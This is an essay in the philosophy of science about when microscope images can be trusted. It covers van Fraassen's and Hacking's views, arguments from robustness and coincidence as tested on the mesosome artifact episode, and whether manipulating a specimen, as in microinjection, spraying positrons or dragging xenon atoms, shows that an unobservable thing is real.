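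Gava's stronger reply uses the example of a hornet's wing. A researcher has a theory of how hornets fly, and a microscope shows details of the wing that don't fit the theory. A constructive empiricist like Bueno says the researcher has observed the details and the theory is wrong about them. Van Fraassen says the microscope and the wing together produced a picture that the theory failed to predict. The theory fails either way, and Gava wonders whether the two accounts differ only in "the narrative".

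This greatly reduces the risk that Dellsén describes. Moving the line could turn success into failure only if a theory predicted every picture correctly but was wrong about the wing. The line still affects more than how the research is described, because once the researcher has a better theory that fits the pictures, Bueno's empiricist will believe its account of the wing's details, and van Fraassen's may not.

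### Doing without the word

John Norton cares only whether an unbroken physical process connects people to what they study, and he gives two examples from his own life in *Experience generalized*. As a teenager he learned to identify gases by smell. Later, as a junior engineer at an oil refinery, he had to make sure that no hydrogen remained in a vessel before anyone let oxygen in, because the mixture could explode. Hydrogen has no smell, so he took samples to a laboratory, where an analyst ran them through a gas chromatograph. This process connected him physically to the gas in the vessel, as smelling had connected him to other gases.

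Such a connection doesn't have to produce anything like a view of the object. In ptychography, a microscope records many overlapping patterns that look like blurs, and a computer combines them into a sharp picture that nobody could have seen through the instrument. The method works with poor lenses or none. Some early radar screens showed only a blip whose height gave the distance to a ship or aircraft. By this standard, all three kinds of microscope can provide experience of a specimen, even though a scanning tunnelling microscope's picture is a chart of where its tip went.

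However, a continuous connection is an easy condition to meet. Light travelled without a break from the tissue to the eyes of the microscopists who saw globules in it. Norton therefore adds that the process must faithfully reflect the properties of the object and that people must be able to tell those properties from artifacts. These two requirements matter more than continuity. Hacking's arguments from interference, coincidence and the grid were meant to help meet them, and none of those arguments depends on the word "observe".

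Even for van Fraassen, calling something observable does little to settle whether to trust an instrument that shows it. Gava quotes an example from Angus Menuge, in which someone watches foxes in complete darkness with an infrared camera. Foxes are observable, so van Fraassen has no objection in principle to believing in them. But whether the watcher should believe that there is a fox by the hedge tonight depends on how well the camera works. Like a biologist using a microscope, she has to ask what the shape on the screen depends on and how she can tell. Similarly, people believe in the moons of Jupiter because they trust telescopes.

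The question of whether the biologist is justified in trusting a picture therefore stays almost the same if we drop the word "observing". It even becomes clearer, because she can ask it about one detail at a time. She might trust the picture for the direction of some lines but not for their spacing.

Van Fraassen can't give up the word so easily, because his account of the aim of science depends on a line somewhere between the observable and the unobservable. He could say "visible to the unaided eye" instead, but he would then have to explain why someone who trusts a well-tested camera about the fox may withhold trust from an equally well-tested microscope about the hairs on a paramecium. He couldn't explain this by saying that the microscope is less reliable.

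## When agreement between instruments is evidence

The strength of Hacking's argument from coincidence depends on how much likelier two pictures are to agree if the dots are real than if they are artifacts:

P(agreement | real) / P(agreement | artifact)

where the upright bar means "given that". This is the number that multiplies a person's earlier odds, so if it is 1, the agreement is no evidence at all.

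Philosophers usually call this kind of reasoning robustness. *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (2014) defines robustness analysis as raising the probability of a hypothesis by getting the same result from several alternative methods. William Wimsatt, who did much to establish the term, warned in 1981 that robustness can be an illusion when the methods only look independent. His example was a set of mathematical models of natural selection between groups. All the models implied that such selection is weak, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak.

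### Luck and common faults

Suppose a picture is divided into a 10-by-10 grid and shows ten dots, each in a different square. If a second instrument scattered ten spurious dots at random among the squares, its chance of hitting the same ten would be about 1 in 17 trillion, since there are about that many ways to choose ten squares out of 100. Real micrographs rarely match perfectly, but the chance that at least eight of the ten dots coincide is still only about 1 in 96 million.

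Now suppose that both pictures come from specimens that went through the same preparation, and that if the dots are artifacts, there is a 20 per cent chance that the preparation made them. In that case both microscopes will faithfully show the same spurious dots. Let s be the chance that an artifact comes from a shared step, and c the chance of an accidental match. Then

P(agreement | artifact) = s + (1 − s)c

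With s at 0.2 and c at 1 in 17 trillion, this comes to 0.2. If real dots would almost certainly appear in both pictures, the ratio is 1/0.2, or 5, which is useful evidence but far weaker than 17 trillion to one. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 83 per cent confident that the dots are real.

Once luck is ruled out, the ratio can't rise above 1/s, however many dots match. If s is 20 per cent, twenty matching dots leave the ratio at 5, and a hundred more slices or a third microscope wouldn't raise it if they all depended on the same preparation. If a picture made without the suspect step shows the same dots and brings s down to 1 per cent, the ratio rises to 100. Van Fraassen suggests that people adjust instruments until they agree. That adjustment would be another shared cause, so it should be counted in s.

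Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* bases an account of robustness on a similar idea. On this view, a further method adds support when its result can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. The methods must differ in whatever the rival explanation depends on, but they needn't differ in every respect. Klodian Coko's 2020 paper on what he calls multiple determination also treats the force of agreement as something to assess case by case.

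The strength of the platelet evidence therefore depends on which steps the two microscopes shared. In the experiment *Microscopes* describes, the researchers used the same slices for both pictures, so both depended on everything that had happened to the platelets up to and including the slicing. Each slice had also been through the electron beam, which can damage biological material, before the dye was applied. If the beam had left burnt spots that took up the dye, the two pictures would have matched even though electrons and fluorescence have almost nothing in common.

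Hacking infers from the match that the dots are not an artifact of the electron microscope. He then contrasts artifacts of the two physical processes with real structures in the cell. This contrast leaves out structures that are in the slice but were never in the living platelet.

Later evidence makes this possibility unlikely for dense bodies. The electron micrograph of a whole, air-dried platelet shows the dots without slicing or fixative. Platelets from people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome lack the dots under the same kind of beam, so the beam alone can't be making them. It might still gather into dots something that is spread out in a living platelet. Fluorescence images of slices that had never been in an electron microscope would test this directly. Hacking was probably right about the dots, but the unrelated physics of the two microscopes provides less of the support for his conclusion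 than he suggests.

### Bags of membrane in bacteria

Microbiologists had meanwhile spent years studying a structure for which the preparation mattered far more. In 1953, Chapman and Hillier saw bodies at the edge of *Bacillus cereus* cells, near where dividing cells were building new cross walls. With better ways of preparing cells, microscopists saw bags of folded membrane attached to the cell membrane. Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960. They appeared mostly in Gram-positive bacteria, which have a thick wall outside a single membrane.

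Researchers soon proposed functions for mesosomes. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls that Woutera van Iterson took them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the parts of animal and plant cells that supply energy. Antoinette Ryter proposed that they anchor a bacterium's DNA to its membrane, then help separate the copies by splitting in two. By 1974, according to Higgins and Daneo-Moore, in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells*, proposed functions also included secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation. Most of these proposals rested on where mesosomes appeared and how many there were. Biochemists had trouble purifying mesosomes because nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that clearly occurred only in them.

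Most pictures of mesosomes came from thin sections. To make a section, a microscopist fixes the bacteria by soaking them in a chemical such as osmium tetroxide or glutaraldehyde, which stops the cells' activity and hardens their structures. She then removes the water, embeds the cells in plastic, slices them and stains the slices with heavy metals.

Freeze-fracture avoids nearly all of this. The microscopist freezes the cells, breaks them open in a vacuum and coats the broken surface with metal. She cleans away the cell and looks at the metal replica. Nanne Nanninga began using the method on *Bacillus subtilis* in Amsterdam around 1967. At first the results seemed to support what thin sections had shown, and Nanninga's *Structural Features of Mesosomes* (1968) describes the mesosome's outer envelope as it looks after freezing. But Nanninga eventually concluded that mesosomes did not show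 up in freeze-fractured cells unless the cells had first been fixed with osmium tetroxide.

When Nanninga presented this at conferences, he met disbelief and "sometimes outspoken hostility". The 1971 paper ended with only a caution that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed cells. Nanninga now describes that wording as a softened version of what he thought.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore looked for mesosomes in *Streptococcus faecalis* cells cut or broken lengthwise through the middle. They studied at least 50 cells for each treatment.

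| Treatment of the cells | Thin sections with mesosomes | Freeze fractures with mesosomes |
|---|---|---|
| Glutaraldehyde | about 75% | 72% |
| Osmium tetroxide | 66–68% | 65% |
| No fixative, chilled, glycerol added | no figure | 50% |
| No fixative | no figure | about 5% |

In glutaraldehyde-fixed cells, the two techniques agree to within about three percentage points on how many cells have mesosomes, and both show them mostly on the septum, the partition that forms when a cell divides. The electron microscope specimens are very different, one a slice of stained plastic and the other a metal cast of broken ice, but both come from cells soaked in glutaraldehyde. Without it, the number of cells with mesosomes falls from about 36 in 50 to about 3 in 50.

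Two percentages can also match by chance. A spurious technique that was equally likely to give any figure from 0 to 100 would come within three points of 72 about 6 per cent of the time. Skaer used a far more demanding test, comparing the positions of particular dots in particular slices.

The finer details of the mesosomes did not agree so well. After glutaraldehyde, a mesosome looked like a bag of tubes and bubbles on a stalk. After osmium tetroxide, it looked like a tightly packed onion and had between a little over half and two-thirds as much membrane in each section. The figure of 65 per cent for osmium-fixed fractures comes only from the best fractures. Most osmium-fixed cells broke badly and looked smeared, and in most experiments only 8 to 14 per cent showed mesosomes. The researchers chose good fractures by the fine grain of the cell's interior, not by whether mesosomes were present,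 but the agreement still depended on a judgement about which pictures to count.

### Made by the fixative or hidden by the fracture

The results in the table could mean that the fixative creates mesosomes or that it makes existing ones easier to see. Higgins and Daneo-Moore preferred the second explanation. They suggested that a break in an unfixed cell usually runs straight across a mesosome, which makes the mesosome hard to recognise, and that fixation makes the break follow the mesosome's surface. They thought glycerol has the same effect.

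Higgins and Daneo-Moore had reasons for this. Nanninga had suggested that a fixative might cause cells to form mesosomes by disrupting their chemistry. Higgins and Daneo-Moore checked whether fixed cells went on making DNA, RNA, protein or membrane material, and found that both fixatives quickly stopped production of all four. They had found earlier that mesosomes changed size when they blocked particular processes in living cells. Blocking protein synthesis with an antibiotic, for example, nearly doubled the area of mesosomal membrane in a section. They took these changes as a sign that mesosomes are real.

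Neither reason is strong. A fixative could make existing membrane buckle without any new synthesis. The change in size shows that mesosomes depend on the state of the living cell, but an artifact formed from the cell's own membrane would too.

Another technique made the hidden-mesosome explanation much less plausible. For *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues froze bacteria with the water still in them, cut thin sections and imaged them without fixing, drying or staining. A knife cuts through whatever lies in its path, so a mesosome couldn't be missed because of where a break happened to run. The sections resolved details of about 3 nanometres and showed a single membrane 5.5 nanometres thick, so a mesosome, which is a bag full of membranes, should have been visible. The researchers concluded that mesosomes are artifacts, and found that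 they appear in large numbers during osmium fixation.

Cutting frozen cells causes severe damage of its own. But the damage always follows the direction of the cut, so the researchers could recognise and discount it. A microscopist can do this without a theory of how ice breaks.

Most microbiologists came to accept that the mesosomes of the 1960s were artifacts, but osmium was not the only treatment that produced them. Glutaraldehyde did too, and glycerol, which is not a fixative, raised the figure in unfixed cells to 50 per cent. These three chemically different treatments each gave bags of membrane in much the same place. By Hacking's reasoning, that should be a preposterous coincidence unless mesosomes are real.

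The common cause probably lies in the bacterium. If the membrane of a Gram-positive cell is prone to buckle inward near the septum, quite different disturbances could make it buckle there, just as a cracked cup will break along the same line whether someone drops it, heats it or squeezes it. More recent work fits this idea. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, researchers treated *Bacillus subtilis* with a toxin and often found mesosome-like structures, which were not conspicuous in untreated cells. *Mechanism of action of sprG1-encoded type I toxins in Staphylococcus aureus* reports similar structures, frequently at the septum, within 20 minutes after researchers made the bacteria produce one of their own toxic peptides. Control cells had intact membranes.

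Two treatments can have nothing in common physically or chemically and still produce the same artifact, which is a serious problem for the argument from coincidence. The line between "real" and "artifact" is also not always clear. A mesosome-like bag in a poisoned cell may be partly caused by the fixative, but it is still evidence that something has happened to the membrane.

The latest complication comes from a different kind of bacterium. In *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026) rapidly froze whole cells, photographed them from many angles and used a computer to build three-dimensional images. About 35 per cent of the cells had folds of the inner membrane extending inward, mostly at the tips. They used no chemical fixative, so these folds can't be the artifact that chemical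 fixation produced in earlier work.

Afonso and colleagues also point out that the folds appeared in separate cultures of two strains and resemble folds that other groups have seen in other species, which makes a fluke unlikely. But the other groups they cite also froze their cells, and Afonso and colleagues moved all their own samples from a growth plate into a salt solution before freezing them, so the repetition doesn't test whether either step caused the folds. The folds may well be real, but they don't show that the mesosomes of *Bacillus* were real, which largely disappeared when microscopists stopped using fixatives.

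### What persuaded the microbiologists

Philosophers later argued over the mesosome as a test of the kind of argument Hacking had made in *Representing and Intervening*. Nicolas Rasmussen began the dispute in 1993. According to Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994), he argued that microscopists had spent some fifteen years treating pictures from a variety of techniques as support for mesosomes, and had then decided that the techniques had produced the mesosomes. Rasmussen concluded that robustness had failed the test because it had not allowed microscopists to "decide reliably between conflicting observations".

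Rasmussen also saw the episode as a case of what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. To know whether an experiment is working, people need to know what result it should give, but to know that, they need a working experiment. Collins's main example was a 1970s dispute over gravitational-wave detectors. One physicist had reported strong waves. Physicists who believed him tended to blame the detectors that found nothing, and the others blamed his. A believer in mesosomes could similarly say that freeze-fracture failed to show them, and a sceptic could say that fixation created them.

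Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research supports the opposite conclusion. The more robust body of data ultimately counted against mesosomes, and microscopists were right to use robustness, as they did, to identify them as artifacts. In a 1995 paper, Culp extended this answer to Collins. Every technique depends on assumptions, but researchers can break the circle by using techniques that depend on different ones.

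In *Mesosomes*, Hudson (1999) rejected Culp's account and doubted that robustness matters much. Hudson argued that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they worked out which way of preparing cells was trustworthy and believed what it showed. If freezing preserves a bacterium faithfully and frozen bacteria have no mesosomes, then mesosomes are artifacts, and there is no need to count how many techniques agree.

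Some of what microbiologists knew about freezing fits this description. Nanninga recalls that frozen yeast cells could keep growing after they thawed. A cell that survives freezing can't have been badly damaged, whereas fixation kills cells. But survival doesn't show that freezing left every internal structure unchanged, since a cell might lose a delicate fold of membrane and form it again later.

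Hudson extended the case against robustness in a 2014 book, *Seeing Things*, which also covers dark matter and Perrin's work on atoms. According to Jacob Stegenga's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hudson's central complaint is that nobody has said clearly what it means for methods to be independent. It could mean that they use different physical processes or rely on different theoretical assumptions, or it could be defined in terms of probabilities.

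The philosopher Elliott Sober used probabilities to explain when agreement is evidence. Two witnesses are independent if, once we know whether what they report is true, one witness's report makes the other's no more or less likely. Suppose each witness reports a fire 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 30 per cent of the time when there isn't. One report favours a fire by 3 to 1, and two independent reports favour it by 9 to 1. If the second witness only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 3 to 1.

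Hudson objected that by the same reasoning a witness would be independent of herself, so hearing her twice would be as good as hearing two people. Stegenga shows that this is a mistake. Once we know she reported a fire, the probability that she reported it is 1, not 0.9, so her report isn't independent of itself. Sober's definition survives the objection and is clear enough about what independence is, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether two microscopes are independent.

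Hudson's other main argument is that when one method is the most reliable, scientists can ignore the rest. Stegenga answers with an example from medicine. One small randomised trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2 per cent, while ten large studies of a type many people consider less reliable find that it increases the risk by 1 per cent. A doctor who ignored the ten studies would be discarding evidence. Reliability comes in degrees, and results from the second-best method can still change what people should believe.

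I find it hard to see that Culp and Hudson are describing different experiments.

Both accounts rest on what happened when microscopists examined cells without fixation, but neither is complete. Higgins and Daneo-Moore had results from frozen cells in 1974 and still believed in mesosomes, so a trusted technique was not enough to settle the matter while someone could explain why it had not shown them. Culp appeals to the more robust body of data, which requires a way to decide which techniques count as separate. Simply counting the techniques that had shown mesosomes in the 1960s would have supported the belief that they were real.

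Schupbach's account fits the mesosome episode better than counting the methods that agreed. Freeze-fracture without fixative removed the step that fixed sections and fixed fractures had shared. Frozen sections then ruled out the possibility that the fracture had missed the mesosomes. Rasmussen was right that agreement misled people for years, but the experiments show that microscopists could escape the circle, because they could test what happened without osmium before deciding whether mesosomes were real.

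The dispute continued in Hudson's *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003), which answers Rasmussen's harsh 2001 attack on philosophers who base their claims about science on its history. When Nanninga looked back on the philosophical literature, he was pleased that Hudson had at least counted him as a scientist.

### Finding out whether two instruments are independent

A technician can sometimes test whether two instruments' faults are independent without knowing how either instrument works. Suppose each instrument shows spurious bodies in 10 per cent of specimens that are known to contain none. If the faults are independent, both instruments should go wrong on about 10 specimens in 1,000. If the faults have a common cause, both may go wrong on as many as 100.

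The test needs specimens whose structure people already know. Hacking's lettered grids can be used to test a microscope's optics but not fixation, because a metal grid doesn't buckle in osmium tetroxide. Testing whether fixation produced mesosomes would have required a bacterium that everyone agreed had none, and nobody had one in 1970.

A microscopist can test whether a structure is an artifact by changing one step of the procedure at a time and checking whether the structure still appears. She needs to know what was done to the specimen, but not why each step has its effect. Nanninga's comparison of fixed and unfixed cells pointed to fixation as the source of mesosomes before anyone could explain how a fixative might produce them.

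But the comparison couldn't show whether fixation made mesosomes or revealed them. To find out, microscopists had to know how a frozen cell breaks, because they couldn't otherwise interpret a membrane's absence from a fracture. The inventors of freeze-fracture thought a break runs along either side of a membrane. In 1966 Daniel Branton gave evidence that it splits the membrane down the middle, and people took some time to accept this.

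Microscopists also learned much of this by trial. To check Branton's claim, Nanninga kept both halves of a broken specimen, made a replica of each and tried to find the same bacterium on both. In the first attempt, Nanninga printed each grid at about 10 square metres, laid the prints on the library floor and walked over them with a pointing stick. Nanninga also fractured fixed cells, thawed them and cut them into ordinary thin sections to see where the breaks ran, and both methods supported Branton's claim.

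Trial therefore can't establish independence if it only means collecting more pictures that agree. The microscopist also has to know what was done to each specimen and how each step might produce the structure she sees, or she won't know which step to change. Most of this is knowledge of preparation damage and rules of thumb, which Hacking's account can easily accommodate, and she can learn much of it at the bench. Abbe's theory of the image would not have helped anyone decide whether mesosomes were real.

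Hacking was right that people can judge agreement between instruments without knowing much optics, but his test of independence is too narrow. He asked only whether two instruments form their images by unrelated physics. In the mesosome case, the trouble came from what had happened to the bacteria before they were imaged, and perhaps from how their membranes respond to being disturbed.

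## What manipulating a specimen proves

Nanninga got more than another picture when he left out the fixative and the mesosomes disappeared, because he had changed one thing and seen what changed with it. Hacking's example of such a change was a biologist injecting fluid into a cell by turning a screw, an example van Fraassen did not answer in 1985. We need to know what counts as interfering before we ask whether it gives a better reason to believe the image than looking does.

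### Acts that count as interventions

A person can change something, see a result and still be wrong about the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples. In the first, an experimenter checks the air pressure each morning and freely chooses to set a barometer's dial low whenever the pressure is low. Storms follow the low settings because low pressure comes before storms, even though the settings do nothing. In the second, patients who take a useless drug recover faster because the experience of being treated helps them.

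The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention in a way that excludes both. An act is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions. The act alone sets X, overriding whatever set X before. Unlike giving the drug, it doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It has no cause that, like the air pressure, also affects Y by such a route. And it leaves Y's other causes as they were. If Y changes when an intervention changes X, X is a cause of Y.

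According to Woodward (2000), any process with the right causal characteristics counts as an intervention, whether or not it involves people. So the biologist's sense of doing something to the cell is not evidence in itself. The evidence depends on the causal path from her act to the image.

### The needle against the definition

In microinjection, the act is turning the screw. X is the amount of injected fluid in the chosen part of the cell, and Y is the image of that part. Each condition could fail, and the biologist can check whether it has.

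| Condition | How microinjection could fail it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| The act alone sets X | Fluid leaks from the needle even when the screw is still | Leave the needle in a cell without turning the screw |
| The act affects Y only through X | The needle itself bends the light, or her hand jogs the slide | Turn the screw with an empty needle in the cell |
| No other cause of Y prompts the act | She turns the screw when she sees the cell begin to swell | Toss a coin to decide whether to turn it |
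| Y's other causes stay as they were | The lamp flickers or the focus drifts | Compare a cell nearby that she leaves alone |

Suppose she uses twenty cells, tosses a coin for each and turns the screw only on heads. An assistant who doesn't know the results then looks at the images and says which cells received fluid. If the images had no connection with the screw, the assistant would get all twenty right by luck about once in a million attempts.

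She can see the coin, the screw, the plunger and the lamp with her naked eye, so she can establish without trusting the microscope that turning the screw changes the image. But she sees the needle's tip and the cell only in the image, so she has to trust the microscope to conclude that she changed the image by changing the cell.

She can reduce this reliance. Van Fraassen pointed out that nobody can hold a ruler against a platelet, but the screw that positions a needle can serve as one. Suppose it advances the needle half a millimetre per turn. She can confirm with an ordinary ruler that ten turns move it 5 millimetres. A hundredth of a turn should then move the tip 0.005 millimetres, and if the tip crosses a cell in four such steps, the cell is about 0.02 millimetres wide. She can compare this with the image's width divided by the magnification. She has to assume that the screw stays regular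 over small distances, but that assumption doesn't involve optics.

Sometimes the result can also be seen without a microscope. In a fertility treatment that clinics have used since the early 1990s, an embryologist injects a single sperm into an egg under a microscope. If all goes well, a baby is born about nine months later.

### Spraying a ball of niobium

Hacking drew a much larger conclusion from an experiment that did not involve microscopes. Physicists at Stanford were looking for free quarks, which would carry a third or two thirds of an electron's charge. They gradually changed the charge on a small superconducting ball of niobium and watched where it passed from negative to positive. Suppose the ball starts with three surplus electrons, a charge of −3. Adding positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts, brings the charge to −2, −1 and then 0. If a free quark of charge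 +⅓ is on the ball, the charge instead goes from −2⅔ to −1⅔, −⅔ and +⅓, and never equals zero.

Hacking asked a friend how they changed the charge on the ball. The friend said they sprayed it with positrons to raise the charge or with electrons to lower it. Hacking wrote that this made him a scientific realist: "if you can spray them then they are real."

The physicists were using positrons to look for something else, not testing whether positrons exist. Entity realism, the view Hacking built on such cases, holds that we should believe in unobservable things that scientists use in this way, even if we doubt the theories about them. Its supporters also accept what Hacking calls "home truths", modest generalisations such as those about an electron's mass and charge. Miller (2016), in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, lists neutrinos and black holes among the things the view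 leaves out.

Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, reports Dudley Shapere's complaint that Hacking doesn't distinguish between what people can't interfere with and what they can't use. The distinction matters for microscopes. In microinjection, the needle is the tool, and the cell is what the biologist changes. The cell becomes a tool only if she uses it to study something else, for example by injecting genetic material into a frog's egg so that the egg makes a protein she wants. Most of what microscopists believe is real, including Skaer's dense bodies when he first photographed them, would fail a test that required them to use it as a tool. Entity realism is therefore a poor guide to which microscope images to trust, whatever its merits in physics.

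### Five arguments Hacking might have meant

Hacking describes the spraying at length but never sets out an argument from it step by step. Miller finds five arguments that Hacking might have had in mind, and distinguishes them by what would justify the conclusion.

One reading of Hacking's argument is as a no-miracle argument: physicists control electrons so well that their success would be a miracle if there were no electrons. On this reading, such control is a different and more impressive kind of success than that of the many past theories that worked well but turned out false. Hacking denies that he is inferring the reality of electrons from success, since physicists already rely on electrons when they design the equipment. Miller thinks the reading is still defensible, because a philosopher can argue from the physicists' success even if the physicists don't. The argument won't persuade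 van Fraassen, who rejects inference to the best explanation.

On another reading, experimenters ought to believe that electrons exist because they can't avoid acting as if they do, and their beliefs should be consistent with their actions. Miller replies that this applies only to experimenters, much as religious people's commitments don't oblige everyone else to believe in God. Even if everyone had to believe in electrons, we would still need a further step to show that they exist.

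The argument might instead be transcendental, which means arguing from an activity to what must be true for it to be possible. On this reading, physicists could not do what they do unless electrons existed. Miller finds only a sketch of this argument in Hacking, and cites Margaret Morrison's example of physicists studying charm, a property of some particles, who manipulated quarks before they were convinced that quarks were real.

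Miller names a fourth reading after Giambattista Vico, an Italian philosopher who held that people know the truth about what they make. Hacking does say that the best evidence of understanding a thing's causal powers is being able to build machines that exploit them. But people often produce an effect reliably without fully understanding its causes.

Finally, Hacking may not have offered an argument. Samuel Johnson kicked a stone to answer Berkeley's claim that there is no matter, and Hacking may similarly have thought that laboratory work simply shows people that electrons are real.

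Miller thinks the no-miracle, consistency and transcendental arguments could support one another. Vico's principle is hard to reconcile with them, because realists hold that the truth doesn't depend on what humans can do. If Hacking wasn't making an argument, all the other readings are mistaken.

The microscope case relies only on a limited version of the no-miracle argument. The image either depends on the cell or doesn't, and the biologist compares how likely it would be to change in each case when she turns the screw. She doesn't have to make any claim about the success of science. Vico's principle describes part of Hacking's thinking, since he stresses that biologists make their own needles and that people made the lettered grid "to be just that way". But the principle doesn't cover the cell, which nobody made. Johnson's kick describes how convinced microscopists feel, but Johnson could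 see the stone without an instrument.

### An image that answers back

A constructive empiricist can accept everything the biologist checks with her naked eye. He can agree that the image changes in a certain way when she turns the screw, since this regularity connects only observable things: hands, screws, slides and images. He can use it to predict the next image and leave open whether a cell wall gave way. If she insists that she felt her way through the wall, he can answer that only someone who already trusts the image would describe it like that.

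The best reply is that he has already accepted more than a regularity among pictures. If the biologist replaces the drop of liquid on the slide with a clean one, the same turn of the screw produces a different picture. The drop is observable, so he should agree that the image depends on what is in the drop. He can remain agnostic only about how its contents are arranged.

Seager's comparison to virtual reality offers him a way to do this, because virtual reality responds to what people do. When a trainee surgeon pushes a handle on a simulator, a needle on the screen dents some tissue, breaks through and draws blood. Her push really does cause the picture to change, and she could confirm this by tossing a coin to decide when to push, even though there is no actual tissue.

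A responsive image is therefore not enough to show that the thing in it exists. Still, the trainee could discover that she is using a simulator by looking behind the screen or by finding that the image does not depend on what she puts on the table. A microscope's image does depend on the specimen. A defender of Seager's comparison could reply that the specimen does what the computer program does in the simulator. But a simulator that shows the same puncture when the trainee returns the next day must have stored it, so this reply concedes that the specimen contains something that changed when the needle went in and stayed changed.

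That thing might not be laid out like a wall around a bag of fluid, just as a computer's memory isn't laid out like tissue. The positioning screw helps test this, because the image dents when the biologist has moved the needle a certain distance from one side, and dents again when she approaches from the other. If she pushed a needle into a memory chip, she wouldn't find the simulated tissue's outline there. An agnostic can still doubt the last few steps of the screw, as he can doubt the last few halvings of the grid, but he has to doubt both for the same reason, that they are too small for him to see.

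### What the experimenter must already believe

Resnik (1994), in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, attacked the claim that entity realism can do without theory and explanation. In a passage that Gelfert quotes, Resnik argues that nobody can rationally claim to use an unobservable thing as a tool without some evidence for it, and that regarding it as a tool also means claiming that its causal role explains something. Mahr (2020), in *Is Entity Realism the right way to think about Scientific Realism?*, summarises a related charge, that Hacking's experiments depend on theory more than he says.

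Richard Reiner and Robert Pierson reached a similar conclusion in a 1995 paper, also called *Hacking's Experimental Realism*. They argued that Hacking depends on inference to the best explanation as much as other realists do. According to Gelfert, they also argued that showing some unobservable cause was at work on each occasion doesn't show that the causes were all of one kind, "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds."

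An entity realist can answer with a theory of how words refer. Ruyant explains in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice* that, on this theory, "electron" refers to whatever causes the effects that scientists produce in the laboratory, and scientists need only modest knowledge of its causal powers to use the word. Physicists can then keep talking about the same thing when their theories of it change.

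This answers the worry about changing theories but not the worry about kinds. A hydrogen nucleus has the same charge as a positron, so spraying the ball with hydrogen nuclei would raise its charge by the same steps. The ball's behaviour alone can't show which particle the physicists used. They know that from other facts about the source of the spray, and at least some of those facts come from theory, so Resnik seems to be right about the niobium ball.

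His objection is weaker against the needle example. The biologist filled the needle from a bottle she could see, and she needs to know only what screws do and what happens when a bag is punctured. She can also compare likelihoods instead of judging which explanation is best, though van Fraassen can still decline to start with any opinion about the cell.

### Injecting holes

Other critics complained that Hacking's test excludes too much. Gelfert argues that it also counts some things that don't exist as real.

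In 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to control the current through a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity less readily than a metal. They put metal contacts on its surface and expected to inject electrons. After they misplaced one contact, the device amplified the signal well, but only with the voltage reversed. The device, which was the first transistor, behaved as if they had injected positively charged particles.

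Physicists call these apparent particles holes. If nine people sit in a row of ten seats with the left end empty, and each person in turn moves one seat left, the empty seat travels to the right end. In a semiconductor, electrons move and the gap between them moves the other way. The gap appears positive because the missing electron no longer cancels the charge of the atoms around it. Engineers can inject holes, steer them and build amplifiers with them, so by Hacking's slogan holes are real. Yet one home truth about solids is that electrons are the only charges that move freely through them.

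Holes are quasi-particles, collective effects that behave like particles. In a magnon, another quasi-particle, the magnetism of a whole piece of material falls by one unit, as much as if one electron had reversed its spin. No single electron reverses, but each of the N electrons tilts slightly and contributes 1/N of the unit. Gelfert argues that Hacking must either accept all these quasi-particles as real or use theory to explain them away.

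The blog post *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010) says they are, and borrows the philosopher Brigitte Falkenburg's comparison of them to the value of a share. A share price is nothing beyond the behaviour of buyers and sellers, but a person can push it up and lose money when it falls. According to *Making the unreal real*, recent versions of the view that manipulating a thing shows it is real also require properties such as observability, countability and persistence.

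The best answer to Gelfert may be to claim less for manipulation. He agrees that an experimenter who injects holes exploits real causal properties, and denies only that these belong to a new kind of thing. So manipulation revealed a real cause, but it didn't show whether that cause was a particle, a gap or the joint behaviour of a huge number of electrons.

Microscopists have had the same trouble. Higgins and Daneo-Moore enlarged mesosomes with an antibiotic and found something that did depend on the state of the living cell, but they misjudged what it was. Fixation itself alters the cell, and a needle could also create a fold that wasn't there before.

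### Dragging xenon atoms

In 1990, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to drag xenon atoms across a nickel surface cooled to about −269 °C. They stopped the tip above a bump in the image, lowered it until it attracted the atom, moved the tip sideways and raised it again. The next scan showed a bump in the new place and none in the old. They used 35 atoms to spell "IBM" in letters 5 nanometres high.

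This looks like an even better case for Hacking than the needle, but it is harder to check because the same tip moved the atoms and made the picture, whereas the biologist's needle isn't part of her microscope. Lowering the tip might have damaged it and changed the next picture without moving anything on the surface, which would violate Woodward's condition about bypassing X. That probably didn't happen here, because a damaged tip should alter every bump in the picture rather than put one bump in a place someone chose beforehand.

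Van Fraassen could describe the experiment as a set of commands followed by pictures. That description is somewhat easier to defend here than with the needle, because the operator can see neither the working end of the tip nor what it moves. Seager's comparison also seems apt, since the operator works at a screen as she would in a simulator. But Eigler and Schweizer had to let xenon into the chamber to get the bumps, so the bumps depended on something outside the computer.

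Resnik could object that dragging a bump doesn't show that it is a single xenon atom, and that identifying it as one takes some physics and chemistry. Hacking could answer that the identification didn't need a theory of why the bumps appeared. Xenon holds its electrons so tightly that it was not obvious why the microscope showed it at all, and Eigler and colleagues published an explanation only in 1991, after they had moved the atoms.

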